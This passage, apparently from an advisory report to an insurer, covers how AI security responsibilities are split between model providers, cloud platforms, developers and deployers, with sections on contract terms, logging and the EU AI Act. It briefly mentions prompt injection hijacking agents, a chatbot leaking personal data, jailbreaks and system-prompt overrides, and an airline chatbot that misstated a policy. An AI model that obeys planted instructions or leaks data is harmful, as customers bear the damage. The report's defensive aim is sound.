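CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) recommends that every component have exactly one accountable party. In one example, a customer chatbot leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, while the cloud platform is accountable for keeping its customers' systems apart. The application's developer is accountable for guardrails and access controls. The company that deployed the chatbot is accountable for deciding which data it could reach and for handling the incident. The insurer built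 its own email agent, so it has the responsibilities of both the developer and the deploying company.

The rule is harder to apply to agents that work without supervision. CoSAI grades agents from L0 (only provides information) to L5 (fully autonomous). At L4 and L5, it says the application developer shares accountability with the supplier of the agent platform, which is hard to reconcile with its own rule. The insurer's redesigned agent is probably at L4, because it sends routine replies itself and passes exceptions to staff. For such agents, CoSAI expects regular reviews of permissions and a test of the off switch every month or after each deployment.

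CoSAI's framework is voluntary and leaves penalties and compensation to laws and contracts. Customers are likely to blame the company they dealt with, whatever its suppliers agreed to. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement policy.

### What providers promise about prompt injection

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models from several developers through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Prompt injection security* makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection, just as they must prevent SQL injection in applications that use an AWS database. The comparison is weak because, as David C argued, prompt injection has no equally reliable fix. But AWS is right that the customer controls the application, including what a hijacked agent could access.

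Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* makes the company responsible for securing the hosting of models and the platform's safeguards, while customers must reduce the risk of prompt injection. But a Microsoft blog post describes protection against jailbreaks and attempts to override the system prompt as a shared responsibility. Customers should ask which description applies to the service they are buying.

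Customers have less to secure when they buy a finished product. Microsoft recommends starting with ready-made assistants such as Copilot for this reason, although it profits from selling them. Microsoft repaired the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot for all customers, but until then they depended on Microsoft's safeguards.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make customers responsible for supervising OpenAI's agent features and for what those features do. Customers also use third-party apps at their own risk. A 2025 copy of Anthropic's terms also disclaims responsibility for third-party features. OpenAI agrees to cover claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, but not if the customer turned off relevant safety features. The service terms offer no similar protection against losses from a hijacked agent, and they exclude beta features from any indemnity.

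These divisions can leave no one responsible for some flaws. *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports that the author's company found flaws in several AI tools that let outsiders steal data or poison a system's memory. It says AI vendors almost always replied that their security programmes didn't cover anything beyond the model. This is one company's account and gives no count of the replies, but the insurer can easily check before signing by asking each supplier which kinds of flaw it accepts reports about.

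### Model changes, logs and incident notice

Under its services agreement, OpenAI can update its services and promises to email customers if an update materially reduces what a service can do. *OpenAI Business Terms*, from the contract-tracking website ConductAtlas, shows that in August 2026 customers still had only five business days to terminate after such a notice.

An update could also make the model easier to hijack while leaving every feature working. OpenAI might not regard this as reduced functionality, so the insurer might get no notice. Even with notice, five days is very little time to repeat the injection tests and find a replacement. When the insurer asks for a fixed model version, it should also ask how long that version will stay available.

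The insurer also has to keep most of the useful logs itself. A model provider can record the text that its model receives and produces, but the email agent's tool calls run on the insurer's own servers. CoSAI recommends recording:

- the agent's identity and session
- each tool call and its inputs
- messages between agents
- occasions when a person overrode the agent
- attempts to exceed the agent's limits

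These logs can contain customers' details, and CoSAI warns that they may count as records under data regulations. The insurer must therefore decide how long to keep them.

In its data processing addendum, OpenAI (2025) promises notice of a personal data breach "without undue delay" after learning of it, but sets no deadline in hours. The promise covers data that OpenAI and its contractors handle. If a hijacked email agent sent a medical report through the insurer's own mail server, OpenAI would probably never find out. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* divides the work in the same way, with AWS handling incidents in the Bedrock service and customers handling those on their own side.

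The OpenAI addendum also assumes that customers will not send sensitive data, except when a user unexpectedly includes some in free text. The insurer handles medical details every day, so its lawyers should raise this with OpenAI before signing.

### Legal duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its strictest security duties on "high-risk" systems. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* requires these systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Hijacking an agent through prompt injection clearly alters its use, though Article 15 does not name prompt injection.

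The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate", such as a maximum attack success rate. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the technical standards that should fill in the details. Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the rules.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones Articles 15 and 25 of the AI Act until December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. For most systems in use before the relevant date, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the regulation did not postpone the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models.

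Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The insurer's current uses, such as sorting documents and drafting claim assessments, probably fall outside that entry, though its lawyers should confirm this. If the insurer started using its rented model to price health cover, the system would become high-risk.

Article 25 would then make the insurer the system's legal "provider", with all the duties of one, even though another company trained the model. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the original supplier would have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the insurer access for testing. These duties don't apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The insurer should look for such a statement before building anything.

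Article 25 also requires the legal provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The developers of the insurer's open-source gateway would therefore have no such duty, and the insurer would have to do its own checks on the gateway. Regulation 2026/1744 made breaches of these cooperation and agreement duties punishable by fines.

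CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act suggest. The insurer, for example, has no contract with the hub, the classifier's developer or the maker of its base model. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers, which could help smaller buyers that lack the power to negotiate their own.

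### Guidance in the United States and Britain

NIST is writing guidance on applying its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI. Each document, called an overlay, selects and adapts controls for one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists five planned subjects: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for developers. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because a September executive order directed US agencies to use the new term.

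NIST has been slow to develop the overlays. It had planned a first public draft for early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but when it renamed the project on October 20, 2026, the newest document on the project page was an outline from January. The outline (NIST, 2026) covers predictive models, so it is relevant to the insurer's document classifier but not to its email agent. Organisations may choose which suggestions to adopt, so the overlays alone will not bind a private insurer.

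British guidance is also voluntary. The government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, has 13 principles and indicates which apply to developers, to companies that operate AI systems and to those that control the data. For prompt injection, the most useful official advice is probably the National Cyber Security Centre's recommendation to assume that a model can be confused and to limit the damage, which the insurer can do without waiting for a supplier.

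### One platform, several specialists or the provider's own controls

A company can buy AI security from a large vendor it already uses, hire several specialists, or rely on the controls that come with its model. It can also combine these options, and there are reasonable arguments for each.

Forrester expects customers of large vendors to get model scanning, prompt filtering and similar functions inside products they already have, without connecting separate tools themselves. Relying on one large platform also means fewer contracts and fewer places where each company assumes that another is watching. CoSAI describes how separate contracts create blind spots when nobody oversees the whole system. The argument for fewer suppliers is plausible, but neither source supports it with incident data. Forrester also cautions that vendors need time to integrate the startups they buy, so a customer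 may be paying for functions that do not yet work together.

The insurer could buy security tools from several specialists, which have no reason to hide the weaknesses of another company's model. A startup found EchoLeak, which is good evidence for outside checks. The drawbacks are more contracts, overlapping functions and more software that holds the insurer's keys. A larger vendor may also buy one of the specialists.

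Only the provider can change how a rented model responds to planted text, and the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows how much difference this can make. But a buyer who relies on the provider's controls is letting the provider judge its own product, and those controls may not cover models from other companies.

Cloud platforms offer a compromise between these options. According to an AWS blog post, Bedrock's security controls are separate from the choice of model, so a customer could change models and keep them. AWS also recommends enforcing an agent's permissions outside the model, which the insurer can do with any supplier.

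No independent test has compared the three options on the same system, so the insurer should start with what costs least. It can turn on the provider's controls, enforce permissions in its own software and pay an outside specialist to attack the email agent once or twice a year. It should add a platform vendor's guardrail only if it stops more attacks in the insurer's own tests. A company with hundreds of agents from several suppliers would have a stronger reason to buy one platform, because it could not redesign each agent.

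### Contract terms for a supplier that may be sold

A vendor can be taken over faster than a customer can replace its product. Koi's sale closed in eight weeks, which would leave little time to test a replacement, negotiate its price and connect it to existing systems. Customers should therefore agree on exit terms when they first sign, while the vendor is still trying to win their business.

| Term | What the insurer should ask for | What could happen without it |
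|---|---|---|
| Exportable logs and rules | A complete copy in a documented format, at any time | The insurer loses evidence of old incidents and has to rewrite its rules |
| Notice of a change of ownership | Written notice when the sale becomes public, and a right to leave with a refund | A competitor, or the insurer's model provider, could end up owning the product |
| Support period | Security fixes and updated detection for at least 12 months after a sale or withdrawal | The filter keeps running but misses new attacks |
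| Exit help | Staff time for the move, then written confirmation that the vendor has deleted the insurer's data | Customers' messages stay with a former supplier |
| Right to test | Permission to attack the product, repeat the tests after each update and share the results with advisers | The insurer cannot tell whether the new owner has weakened the product |

OpenAI's data processing addendum gives customers 30 days to object to a new subcontractor that will handle their data. If the two sides cannot resolve the objection, either can end the affected service, and OpenAI refunds the unused prepaid fees. The insurer could ask a security vendor for the same terms if the vendor's ownership changes.

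The addendum is less useful as a template for testing terms. It allows at most one audit a year, at the customer's expense, and OpenAI may sometimes provide a summary of existing audit reports instead. The audit covers OpenAI's handling of personal data, not its models' resistance to prompt injection, so the insurer needs separate permission for attack tests.

Before signing, the insurer should also ask for evidence of the supplier's security. CoSAI suggests that model providers supply at least their red-team results, documentation of their training data and a list of software components. Cloud platforms should provide a summary of their penetration tests, a commitment on incident response times and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines whether security controls worked over several months.

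After buying Protect AI, Palo Alto Networks merged the startup's tools into Prisma AIRS, although the public database of flagged models was still in use in January 2026. It is unclear how much work the change created for Protect AI's paying customers.

A customer whose security vendor has been acquired should ask the new owner which functions work now, whether it will sell them separately or only in a bundle, and who will provide support and at what price. The customer then has to check that its scanning rules and past results carry over, and that the new product still blocks a forbidden file before anyone loads it. It should run the old and new products side by side until they give the same results on a set of models known to be malicious or harmless.

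The insurer can rehearse this once a year without waiting for a sale. Staff export the guardrail's rules and logs, switch it off in a copy of the email system, and try to run the copy with only the provider's controls. If they cannot read the exported files or the email agent stops working, the insurer has time to fix the problem while the supplier is still obliged to help.
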